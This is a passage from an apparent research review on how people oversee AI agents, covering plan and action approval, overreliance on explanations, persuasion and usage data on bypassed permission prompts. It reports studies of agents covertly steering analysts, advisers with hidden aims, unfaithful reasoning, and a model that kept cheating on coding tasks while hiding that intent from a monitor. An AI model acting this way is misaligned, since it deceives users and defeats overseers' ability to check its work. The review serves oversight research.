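He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as exchanging currency and booking a flight. GPT-3.5-turbo, an early language model, wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into one action. Three of the plans were correct and three were flawed. The researchers formed four groups of about 60 people by combining two choices:

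- At the planning stage, people either received the agent's plan as it was or could edit it.
- During the work, they either received the results or supervised each action, with the option to approve it, comment on it or replace it.

Participants then said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. When they couldn't edit it, they trusted flawed plans about 87% of the time, averaged over the three tasks, and correct plans about as often. Letting participants edit the plan didn't make their trust match its quality any better, and it made the match worse in a simple task about setting alarms.

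That comparison is a little harsh, because a flawed plan could still lead to a good result. In the credit card task, the agent succeeded 78% of the time without human help despite an imperfect plan, so trusting it was sensible. The currency task is a cleaner test. The user wanted to buy euros and sell dollars, and the plan put both transactions into one step. Because the agent performed only one action per step, it always left one out. More than 80% of the people who couldn't edit this plan trusted it. Of the people who could edit it, only about one in eight ended up with both transactions.

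This fault closely resembles the conflicts that Olson and Sarter's pilots missed most often. The plan's aim was right, and its text mentioned everything the user wanted. To find the problem, a reviewer had to use a rule from the tutorial to predict what the software would do with the text.

Editing could also make plans worse. The three correct plans scored 5 out of 5 before people edited them and between 4.3 and 4.8 afterward. In the alarm task, the agent's success rate fell from about 92% to 78%. Refusing a good command only delays the work, but a reviewer who can edit a plan can turn a good one into a bad one.

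Supervising each action helped most in the task of planning a trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but while carrying it out the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, so reviewing the plan could not have caught the mistake. Letting people intervene when the agent chose the itinerary raised the success rate from about one in 20 to more than one in five, though most people who watched the actions still didn't correct the mistake.

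Across all six tasks, the fully automatic agent succeeded 54% of the time and the agent with human help at both stages 56%, which was not a significant difference. People who were more involved reported a higher workload. Current agents make far fewer errors than GPT-3.5-turbo did, so human edits to their plans probably help less often and do harm more often. The remaining flaws may also be harder to see.

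Presenting plans better might help. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) first interviewed ten software practitioners. Six said they skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or simply approved them. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the result. One spent less than five minutes on a plan and then read the resulting code line by line.

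Felder and colleagues then built a display that separates a plan's assumptions, decisions and tests, and lets the developer comment on each. Sixteen developers compared it with the plan modes of Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. With the new display, they spent longer on their reviews, directed more of their comments at what the software should do and how to verify it, and felt more in control. These are signs of more active reading, which should improve oversight if the passive-processing account is right. But the comparison measured how people reviewed plans and whether the agent followed their changes, not how many planted faults they found. The feeling of control meant little in Yan's experiment, so only a count of faults found would settle whether the display works.

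### Checking what the agent did

People who review finished work can compare the result with the request, which should be easier than predicting the result, but they still miss a great deal. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of a computer-use agent, which operates a web browser on the user's behalf. Each study had 12 participants from a large technology company.

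In one study, people handled three tasks at once. For a question about the price of aquarium passes, 10 of 12 final answers were wrong. In six cases the agent had guessed a child's ticket price, and only three of those six users noticed.

In another study, people judged finished answers with the help of different summaries. When the answer was wrong, they recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, which may explain part of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible list of steps can hide a mistake in carrying out one of them, and a reader who would have taken the same steps has little reason to look further.

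The researchers then linked a checklist to the agent's full record and tested it on 12 new people. Overall accuracy was 77% with the checklist and 73% with the ordinary display, a difference too small to mean much in a group this size. With the checklist, people who found an error did so about 40 seconds faster, but those who missed one were more confident, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. The ticks on the checklist came from the agent's own account, so when the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick, which made the false claim as easy to accept as a true one.

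Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, followed reviewers' checks step by step. Thirty-six people used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied tests but had a hidden defect. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%).

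Laziness explains few of the 43 misses. In only six did the person rely on the supplied tests alone. The others ended as follows:

- In 23, the person made a general check, such as running the given example again or asking the agent to check its code.
- In five, they tested for a plausible problem that wasn't the real one.
- In five, they produced a result that exposed the defect and did not realise what it meant.
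- In four, they recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it.

Most failures therefore came before anyone had evidence of a problem. People were active but didn't ask what specifically could be wrong. In 34 of the misses, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Some developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) showed a similar habit, treating passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct.

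Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with agents made no measurable difference. The advanced group had only seven people, but the pattern fits the idea that a reviewer needs to know what a good result should contain.

Supervision can succeed when people are ready to stop the work. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on websites with dark patterns, designs that push users towards choices against their interests. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for these designs when supervising an agent. They often avoided them by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected, which left the work unfinished. Eight participants also said they missed actions while switching between the agent's written plan and the live screen.

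### Which of the older findings recur

Of the classic out-of-the-loop findings, people's tendency to accept plausible proposals has the broadest support in these experiments. Separate research groups have found it with plans, browser answers and code, among crowdworkers and technology employees. The causes differ, though. Many players of the browser game seem not to have read the log, much as a complacent operator doesn't read a gauge. The people who trusted the currency plan had read it but misjudged what the agent would do. A required step that slows people down might help the players but would do little for those who trusted the plan.

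Habituation to prompts and decline over time also seem to recur, though the evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's study. Manzey and colleagues found no such decline between 5 and 20 correct diagnoses. Anthropic's testers may have declined because they saw more prompts, or because each prompt took less effort than a diagnosis. Every session contained only one dangerous command, so the study can't separate the effect of repeated prompts from the effect of dangerous commands being rare.

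Experiencing a failure seems to help less than it did in the laboratory. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people fixed half of the hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 in 11 when one correct task came between. Students in the older experiments kept checking through about 20 correct diagnoses. The contrast rests on six people in one of the groups, and people may learn less from a failed test than from a wrong answer they have already accepted. After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, their success rate with hidden defects rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain part of that rise, but the rise is the best sign so far that telling reviewers what they missed could help.

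Other classic results remain untested on agents. None of these experiments compared reviewers with and without competing work, although that difference decided whether people caught failures on the simulated control panel. None compared an agent of steady quality with an uneven one. They all lasted a few hours at most, and none put the reviewer's own files or money at risk. Nobody has yet varied only the share of harmful requests while keeping the people, commands and stakes the same, which would be necessary to learn how far rarity itself explains the testers' 86% miss rate.

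## Experiments on explanations and persuasion

Unlike an autopilot, a language-model agent can give a reason for every command it proposes. Olson and Sarter blamed some of their pilots' misses on poor feedback, so agents might avoid part of the out-of-the-loop problem by explaining what they are doing and why. An explanation can help a reviewer check an action, but it can also make checking seem unnecessary. People who accepted an agent's wrong answers often did so because its account of the work looked reasonable.

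### Displays that show a machine's reasoning

Human-factors researchers call a machine transparent if its operators can see its current activity, the reasons for it and its next step. The dominant model of transparency, which Chen and colleagues published in 2014, has three levels that roughly match the three parts of situation awareness:

- Level 1 shows the machine's goals and current state.
- Level 2 adds its reasoning.
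- Level 3 adds what it expects to happen, often with the uncertainty of the prediction.

In one application, a robot travelling with a squad of soldiers displayed its remaining resources, its priorities and how its choices were likely to affect future resources. An approval request could similarly show a command, the reason for it and the files it would change.

Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments, most of them in military settings, that compared more and less transparent machines. When people supervised a machine or responded to its proposals, transparency tended to improve their situation awareness and performance without adding to their workload. Van de Merwe's dissertation on ship collision avoidance, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports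 the same pattern. Extra information doesn't necessarily add work, because an operator who can see a machine's prediction doesn't have to work it out.

In an experiment by Mercado and colleagues (2016), people directing unmanned vehicles chose between two plans from an agent. They chose better when they could see more of the agent's reasoning and predictions, and they took no longer to decide. This is encouraging for approval gates, where reviewers respond to proposals.

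More information doesn't always help, though. Wright, Chen and colleagues had people supervise a convoy while an agent suggested route changes. Access to the agent's reasons made people less complacent, but adding details that were open to interpretation made them more complacent again. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, found the support for Chen's model unconvincing. Researchers had put different information at the same level in different experiments, so two tests of "Level 2" might have little in common. The effects on situation awareness were small or absent, and those on trust sometimes appeared in only part of an experiment.

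The most directly relevant result for agents comes from nuclear power. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, ran three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator. In two of them, displays showed what local devices such as controllers and interlocks were doing, and the crews performed better. In the other, automation took over executing procedures and had its own displays, but there was no such benefit. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution in extending the transparency principle to automation that acts as an agent.

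Perhaps a controller is easier to display because it regulates one thing at a time, while following a procedure involves a sequence of decisions. A separate display may also compete with the plant's own instruments for the crew's attention. One failed replication isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but an agent working through a database migration is much more like the procedure automation than the controller.

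Designers could also connect all of these displays to the values the machine was using, so the priority shown on the screen could be the one in the software. A language model instead generates its explanation as more text, which may have little connection with what led to the command.

### When explanations help people catch errors

Explanations can increase overreliance, which means accepting a machine's advice when it is wrong, even though a bad reason might reveal a wrong answer. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which people judged the sentiment of reviews and answered questions from a law-school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. People who saw explanations were more likely to accept the AI's answer whether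 it was right or wrong.

The explanations raised people's threshold for refusing advice but did little to help them tell good advice from bad. With the same change at an approval gate, reviewers would reject fewer good actions (false alarms) but also approve more bad ones (misses).

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues had 731 people across five studies solve mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check. They made little difference when the maze was easy, because people could check the answer without help. Larger payments for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

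This fits Moray's account of rational checking. In the earlier example, a one-minute check was worthwhile only if the harm would mean losing more than about 1,100 minutes of work. If a list of affected files cut the check to five seconds, that threshold would fall to about 93 minutes. A paragraph on why the deletion is sensible would not lower the threshold, because the reviewer would still have to find out what the command deletes.

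Experiments with language models show a similar split. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made them rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Better models probably contradict themselves less often, so a reviewer who relies on contradictions to spot errors may do worse as agents improve.

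In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2024), Si, Goyal and colleagues asked 80 people to check claims. People who read a model's explanation worked faster than people who used a search engine, but they followed the model too readily when it was wrong. Reading arguments for and against each claim reduced this overreliance, though people still did no better than with the search engine.

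Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to replace ingredients in meals to reduce carbohydrates. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it and others had to ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The results give some experimental support to Mitchell and colleagues' proposal that users record their own view first, though users might well switch off such a step if they could.

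Expertise seems to affect how people use an agent's output. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) describes 20 professionals who used the same agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and so completed less. The participants chose how much to delegate, so weaker analysts may have delegated more. Even so, judging participants only by how much they finished would have favored those whose solutions were more likely to be invalid.

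### Analysts and an agent with an assigned opinion

In most of these experiments, people could compare an answer with a known truth. But much expert work has no single right answer, and a reviewer may have to choose between two reasonable methods. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) tested how far an agent can influence such choices. The 50 participants had professional experience in causal inference, which uses data to estimate what effect something had.

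Each analyst spent about an hour with Claude Code, studying data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative had subsidised an advisory service for farms, and the analyst had to estimate its effect on productivity and recommend expanding the service or ending it. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the four decisions along the way:

- whether to measure output per hectare or per unit of operating cost
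- whether to adjust for differences in the farms' levels of productivity or compare changes over time
- whether the estimate should cover all member farms or only those that had enrolled
- whether to weight farms equally or by how much they produced

For each decision, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The analysts did not know this. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for its option, not to alter the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

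The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time across the four analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The table gives the four effects the researchers preregistered.

| Outcome | Effect of the agent's position | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a particular option in the four analytical decisions | +72 percentage points | below .001 |
| Making a particular final recommendation | +17 points | .069 |
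| Recommending a policy that conflicted with one's own estimate | +23 points | .110 |
| Abandoning a position already taken | +53 points | below .001 |

The 72-point effect means that analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option if the agent favoured it than if the agent favoured the alternative. The same result would occur if the agent determined 72% of decisions and the analysts split evenly on the rest, because they would then choose the agent's favoured option 86% of the time (72% plus half of 28%).

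The effect on the final recommendation was smaller and not statistically significant, but the trial's 50 participants were too few to estimate it precisely. A simple comparison of two groups of 25 would have a margin of error of about 27 percentage points, so the true effect could be close to zero or very large.

The agent may still have influenced the recommendation indirectly, because the choice of how to measure success strongly affects whether a programme looks successful. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's positions on the analytical decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. But exploratory results often shrink when researchers repeat them, and this one comes from only 50 recommendations.

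The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 analysts had started, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on a German site about AI. Late registration leaves some room to choose tests after seeing early results. This could matter for borderline effects, but it is very unlikely to explain a 72-point difference between conditions assigned by coin flip.

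### Whether the analysts noticed

When the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and 15% mentioned the agent. The other 85% may still have been aware of its influence, because analysts defending a statistical method normally give statistical reasons rather than say who suggested it.

The analysts' other answers are better evidence. About half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and KIberblick reports that nobody suspected that the agent's positions had been assigned. Analysts who always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else. A company therefore could not detect the influence by asking people how much they had relied on the agent.

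The agent usually gave its view before the analyst had taken a position, and in 39% of decisions the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. This looks like the passive processing that Endsley describes, but even analysts who had taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. Recording one's own view first may therefore give only limited protection if the agent can argue against it.

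The analysts had experience with the method but not with farming, and nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. Agricultural specialists might have held firmer views about how to measure productivity.

### Influence without an error

The 86% happens to match the miss rate of Anthropic's testers, but the two figures measure different things. Both options in each of the analysts' decisions were defensible, so following the agent was never a mistake and the trial can't provide a miss rate. An analyst who ignored the agent completely would still have agreed with it half the time.

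Herdağdelen and colleagues point out that research on overreliance usually assumes a right answer, so researchers can tell when people rely on a machine too much. When there is no right answer, following a capable agent may be sensible. If two methods are equally good, an analyst gains little from spending 20 minutes choosing between them.

The agent also seems to have improved the work. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI悄悄"带偏"专家* (2026) that 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), all 50 analysts used Claude Code, so differences between groups may account for part of this gap. Even so, a company that removed the agent to protect its analysts' independence could get much worse analysis.

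The influence becomes a problem when the effects of defensible choices accumulate. Suppose an agent's design makes it favour expanding programmes. At each step, it could recommend the defensible measure, comparison or weighting that made expansion look better, and a reviewer who looked only for errors would approve every choice. An agent's plan for a database migration can contain similar choices, such as how long to keep the old copy or how many records to test. Each choice may be reasonable even if together they leave little margin for error.

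Another problem is that people who use the same agent may not reach their conclusions independently. According to KIberblick, when the agent had no assigned position, it chose the same set of five options in 91% of runs. Ten analysts using that agent could therefore reach the same conclusion and appear to confirm one another. Similarly, a second engineer's review of a plan would add little independent scrutiny if both engineers relied on the same model's view of it.

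Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest having agents present the best case for each option or ask for the user's view before giving their own. The experiments by Si and colleagues and by Buçinca and colleagues support both ideas, but their tasks had right answers.

### Persuasion by volume

The agent in the analysts' trial had instructions to be honest and only to argue for one side. An AI that is trying to persuade can be more effective than professional persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss British policy questions by text with an AI or a human persuader and rate their agreement before and after.

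The AI changed opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. Compared with an unrelated conversation, it also increased donations to a charity by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did. Coaching the debaters with the same AI narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The gap disappeared when the researchers made the AI write like the debaters, in messages of about 50 words that took about a minute and a half to arrive. Without these limits, its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once. The limits cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups in the experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People were almost entirely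 unable to tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate.

The result from Hackenburg and colleagues gives a specific reason to worry about long plans. A reviewer who reads 30 confident claims in favour of a migration may be convinced by the number of claims. Limiting an agent's case to 50 words might reduce that effect, but it could also remove information the reviewer needs. The study measured changes of opinion and not the quality of decisions, so it can't show which effect would be larger.

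The comparison with approval gates has other limits. An engineer can often check a claim about a command by running a test or inspecting a list of files, whereas people discussing policy had no such checks. Developers also don't normally tell coding agents to persuade their users. Most of the AI's effect had faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, but this would offer little protection at a gate, where a reviewer needs to be persuaded for only a few seconds.

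Unlike the analysts' trial, an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues had right answers. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that 233 people rated four options in everyday financial or emotional decisions before and after consulting an AI. One option was best in each scenario. Some of the AI advisers had a hidden aim of promoting a worse one, and they raised the odds of people preferring it by roughly five to eight times. Between 76% and 87% of the people who used these advisers still called them helpful.

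A possible defence is to have another model argue against the agent. This would help most if false positions were harder to defend than true ones. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) offers some support. The researchers recorded models' opinions on subjective questions, then had them debate, and found that they were more persuasive when defending positions they already favoured. The researchers caution that this pattern may not persist in highly capable AI. A model can also sincerely favour a bad plan, in which case its greater persuasiveness would work against the reviewer.

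### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An explanation is faithful if it gives the reasons that produced the behaviour. An unfaithful explanation can still be accurate and well argued. The analysts' agent gave honest arguments for measuring output per hectare, but it favoured that option because of a coin flip, and its arguments did not reveal this.

Researchers usually test faithfulness by adding something that could influence a model's answer, then checking whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions what was added. In 2023, Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often and justified it without mentioning the pattern.

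Newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, which could make their explanations more faithful. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in two such models by adding hints to questions, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so these rates may not apply to current agents.

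A model can use a hint without mentioning it, but it may be unable to do a long calculation without writing out the steps. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this distinction in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) and found that when a task was hard enough to require written reasoning, models needed considerable help to hide what they were doing. The results from Guan and colleagues at OpenAI in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) were also encouraging. Software that read a model's reasoning detected misbehaviour better than software that saw only its actions and final answers, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor.

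Training can undo this advantage. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped revealing its intention. Mitchell and colleagues fear that companies may train agents on users' approvals. This could have a similar effect on explanations, because it would reward agents for giving reasons that users like, whether or not those are the agents' real reasons.

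These results support automated monitoring more than human approval. A monitor can read thousands of words of reasoning for every command, while a human reviewer usually sees only a sentence or two that the model wrote for the user. Evidence that the full reasoning is informative doesn't show that this summary is too.

How much the agent's motive matters depends on what the reviewer has to decide. A reviewer deciding whether to let a command delete a folder needs to know what is in the folder and whether a backup exists, and the agent's motive changes neither. Motive matters much more when the reviewer is choosing between defensible options or predicting what the agent will do next.

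### Displays and arguments

A cockpit display can also mislead when a sensor fails or a crowded page hides the important number, as one did for some of Olson's pilots. But an altimeter doesn't select its readings to support a decision or answer a pilot's doubts with more reasons to believe it. A pilot who doubts it can compare it with another instrument that is unlikely to have failed in the same way.

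A reviewer who doubts an agent often asks it to explain, and gets another fluent argument from the same source. In the analysts' trial, when analysts disagreed with the agent, they switched to its side more often than not. They may sometimes have been right to switch, but an engineer who objects to a harmful command and then gives way still approves it, just like one who never looked at it.

The cockpit and control-room findings on feedback therefore support giving reviewers more facts about what an action will do. They offer much less support for giving reviewers more of the agent's reasons. An approval screen could begin with facts that separate software has collected, such as the files a command would delete, the amount it would spend or the address it would write to. The reviewer could make a provisional decision from these facts before reading the agent's case. If the case changed the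 decision, the screen could then show a field for entering the fact that changed it, which the reviewer could check without asking the agent.

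## Usage records and fieldwork on deployed agents

Many users of agents have turned off at least some approval prompts, and a better approval screen can't help them with prompts they no longer see. Experiments rarely show this because participants usually have to answer the prompts they are given. Usage records and fieldwork can show it, but they usually don't show whether an approved action was harmful.

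### Approved, rejected and waived requests

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans.

Many users had also reduced how many prompts they saw. At some point, 62% had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. This figure combines people who switched off every check with people who made a smaller exception, perhaps only once. The 25% of interactive sessions that started in bypass mode are a clearer sign of how common unchecked work had become.

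By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. If these are shares of all users, as they appear to be, nearly everyone who had written a rule had written a very broad one.

A rule that lets an agent run any Python program without approval also lets it delete a folder or upload a customer list. An engineer who writes the rule to stop prompts about a test script may not realise that it permits these much more dangerous actions, because a rule for Python seems limited.

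The 97% approval rate covers only the prompts that remained. Actions in bypass mode produce no prompts, so users must have refused less than 3% of all actions. But users probably waived the most routine prompts first, so the remaining ones may have contained more doubtful requests than the agent's work as a whole.

### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic thinks the high approval rate suggests that many users click without reading, while accepting that most prompts are probably for safe commands. The rate alone can't show whether they read them. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful, and compare two reviewers:

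- One reads every request, stops 90% of the harmful ones and rejects 2.9% of the safe ones, often because a different command would be better.
- The other reads nothing and rejects 3% of requests at random.

Two reviewers can both approve 97% of requests even if one misses 10% of the harmful requests and the other misses 97% of them. An approval rate of 97% would prove that harmful requests were getting through only if more than 3% of requests were harmful. If 6% were harmful, for example, reviewers would have to be missing at least half of them.

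Measuring attention requires knowing which requests were harmful and comparing how often people refused those with how often they refused safe ones. In Anthropic's controlled study, testers approved about 86% of planted dangerous commands. That study comes much closer to such a measurement and is far better evidence that human approval is a weak safeguard.

The 39% rejection rate for plans, by contrast, could make users look more alert to danger than they are. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they intervened in an agent's work, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. The question covered all interventions, not only rejected plans, but a plan is where a user first sees the agent's approach and can change it most easily.

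A person who pays equal attention to plans and commands could therefore reject many more plans than commands. Users who reject 39% of plans must be reading some of them, but they may not be checking them for danger.

Most of these figures date from before August 2026, when auto mode became the default on several Claude Code plans, so later approval rates will cover a different set of requests.

### From approving each step to interrupting

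Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, and the median turn was about 45 seconds.

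Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In aviation terms, users move from management by consent to management by exception as they gain experience.

Other explanations are possible. Anthropic points out that its default settings pushed new users towards approving each action, and that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. People who continue for 750 sessions may also have been different from the start to those who soon give up. And without approval prompts, a user who would once have rejected a command has to press stop instead, so some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that experienced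 users do not intervene much more often; they still left about 91% of turns uninterrupted.

The reasons for interrupting also provide little evidence that people were watching for harm. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user had received enough help. Danger was not among the common reasons listed, although some corrections may have prevented harm.

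Interrupting works well when an agent spends five minutes building the wrong feature, because the user has time to notice and loses little, but not when the agent runs a command that deletes a folder in under a second.

Irreversible actions appear to be rare. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of tool calls by its business customers' agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that a typical session had about four turns, with about ten actions per turn. If the 0.8% also applied to Claude Code, there would be roughly one irreversible action every three sessions. Few of these actions would be harmful, but they would be infrequent enough for a person to read each request carefully.

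Agents can also stop themselves. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In 11% of the cases where it stopped itself, it was seeking approval or confirmation before acting. Such stops could direct people's attention to the few decisions that need it, but an agent may not ask about a step it misjudges as safe.

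### Complacency or sensible sampling?

On Moray's account, people who stop approving every step are complacent only if they check less often than an ideal monitor would. Usage records can't show whether they do, because the records count interventions, not checks. A user who watches an agent for an hour and finds nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who doesn't watch it at all.

Some evidence suggests that people oversee agents sensibly. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. People should intervene less if an agent needs less correction, but Claude itself judged whether these tasks had succeeded. The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues also reviewed some kinds of request more closely than others. While 36% often approved connections to the internet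 or external tools without close review, 21% did so for reading secrets or other sensitive files. However, internet and tool connections can also leak data.

Other answers in the survey fit sensible sampling less well. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained only 2%. If developers were matching supervision to risk, the activity should have mattered much more. However, much of the remaining 70% could come from individual developers adjusting autonomy in their own ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

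Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. For six of the seven types of action, the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving without close review more often than other developers. Moray's reasoning implies that they would review more closely, because a larger possible loss justifies more checking. Some of them may have had strict tests later in the process, and all the answers were self-reported.

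Anthropic found a similar pattern among its business customers. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Complex tasks aren't necessarily dangerous, and approving every step takes longer when there are more steps. Claude's estimates of human involvement also tended to be too high, and Anthropic couldn't see any review customers did later.

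Most users are probably sensible to stop approving every step. But people don't seem to check more when the stakes are higher, and that looks more like complacency.

### How many agents can one person supervise?

A user who no longer has to answer prompts can start a second agent while the first is working. Researchers in robotics faced the same question when one operator began to control several robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed measuring a robot's autonomy by how long its operator could neglect it, and the number of robots one person could handle by "fan-out". The version given by Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, applied to agents, is:

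agents per supervisor = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long an agent can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the supervisor then needs to bring it back to its best performance. For a language-model agent, this includes the time spent reviewing its work and giving the next instruction.

Suppose an agent can run for 10 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of review. While it runs, the supervisor has time to review 2.5 other agents, so the fan-out is 3.5, or three whole agents. A more capable agent might run for 30 minutes but produce work that takes 20 minutes to review. The supervisor then has time for only 1.5 others, and the fan-out falls to 2.5, or two whole agents.

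Longer runs ease supervision only if neglect time grows by a larger factor than interaction time. In this example, neglect time tripled while interaction time grew fivefold. Review time could grow this quickly if later steps depend on earlier ones, because the reviewer has to check both the steps and how they fit together.

Even if review time grows more slowly, the gain may be small. Suppose a reviewer needs two minutes to remember what an agent was doing, plus half a minute for every minute it has worked. The fan-out is 2.4 for ten-minute runs, 2.8 for half-hour runs and 2.9 for two-hour runs. It never reaches 3, however long the agent can work alone. To supervise more agents, the reviewer would need a faster way to check each minute of work, such as a reliable set of tests.

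The formula also gives the time available for each review. A person running six agents that each work for ten minutes between reviews has two minutes per review. If a proper review takes four, either the agents have to wait or the person has to skim. Unlike a neglected drone, which may drift into a wall, an agent waiting for approval does no harm, so a queue mostly causes delay. It becomes a safety problem when the person shortens reviews to clear it.

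Crandall and colleagues describe fan-out as an upper bound for identical robots that work independently. Agents that edit the same program aren't independent, because one agent's change can break another's work. Switching also takes time. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of drone supervision, allowed five seconds for a pilot to regain situation awareness before about 33 seconds of manual control. An engineer returning to half an hour's worth of unfamiliar code would probably need much longer than five seconds.

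People can also misjudge how long a machine can work alone. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) tested the two most common models of fan-out, the number of robots one person can manage, and found that both overestimated it. The paper's replacement model separates how long a robot can operate by itself from how long its operator thinks it can. For example, an engineer might leave an agent alone for 30 minutes. If the agent makes a bad assumption after ten, the engineer then has to correct 20 minutes of work built on it.

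Reading Claude Code's output could make interaction time long. In the analysis of 400,000 sessions, each turn produced an average of 2,400 words, which would take ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Users don't need to read all of it, but someone who tried to would leave the agent idle most of the time. People with more expertise in the task also had more to review. Their prompts each led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with 5 actions and 600 words for novices.

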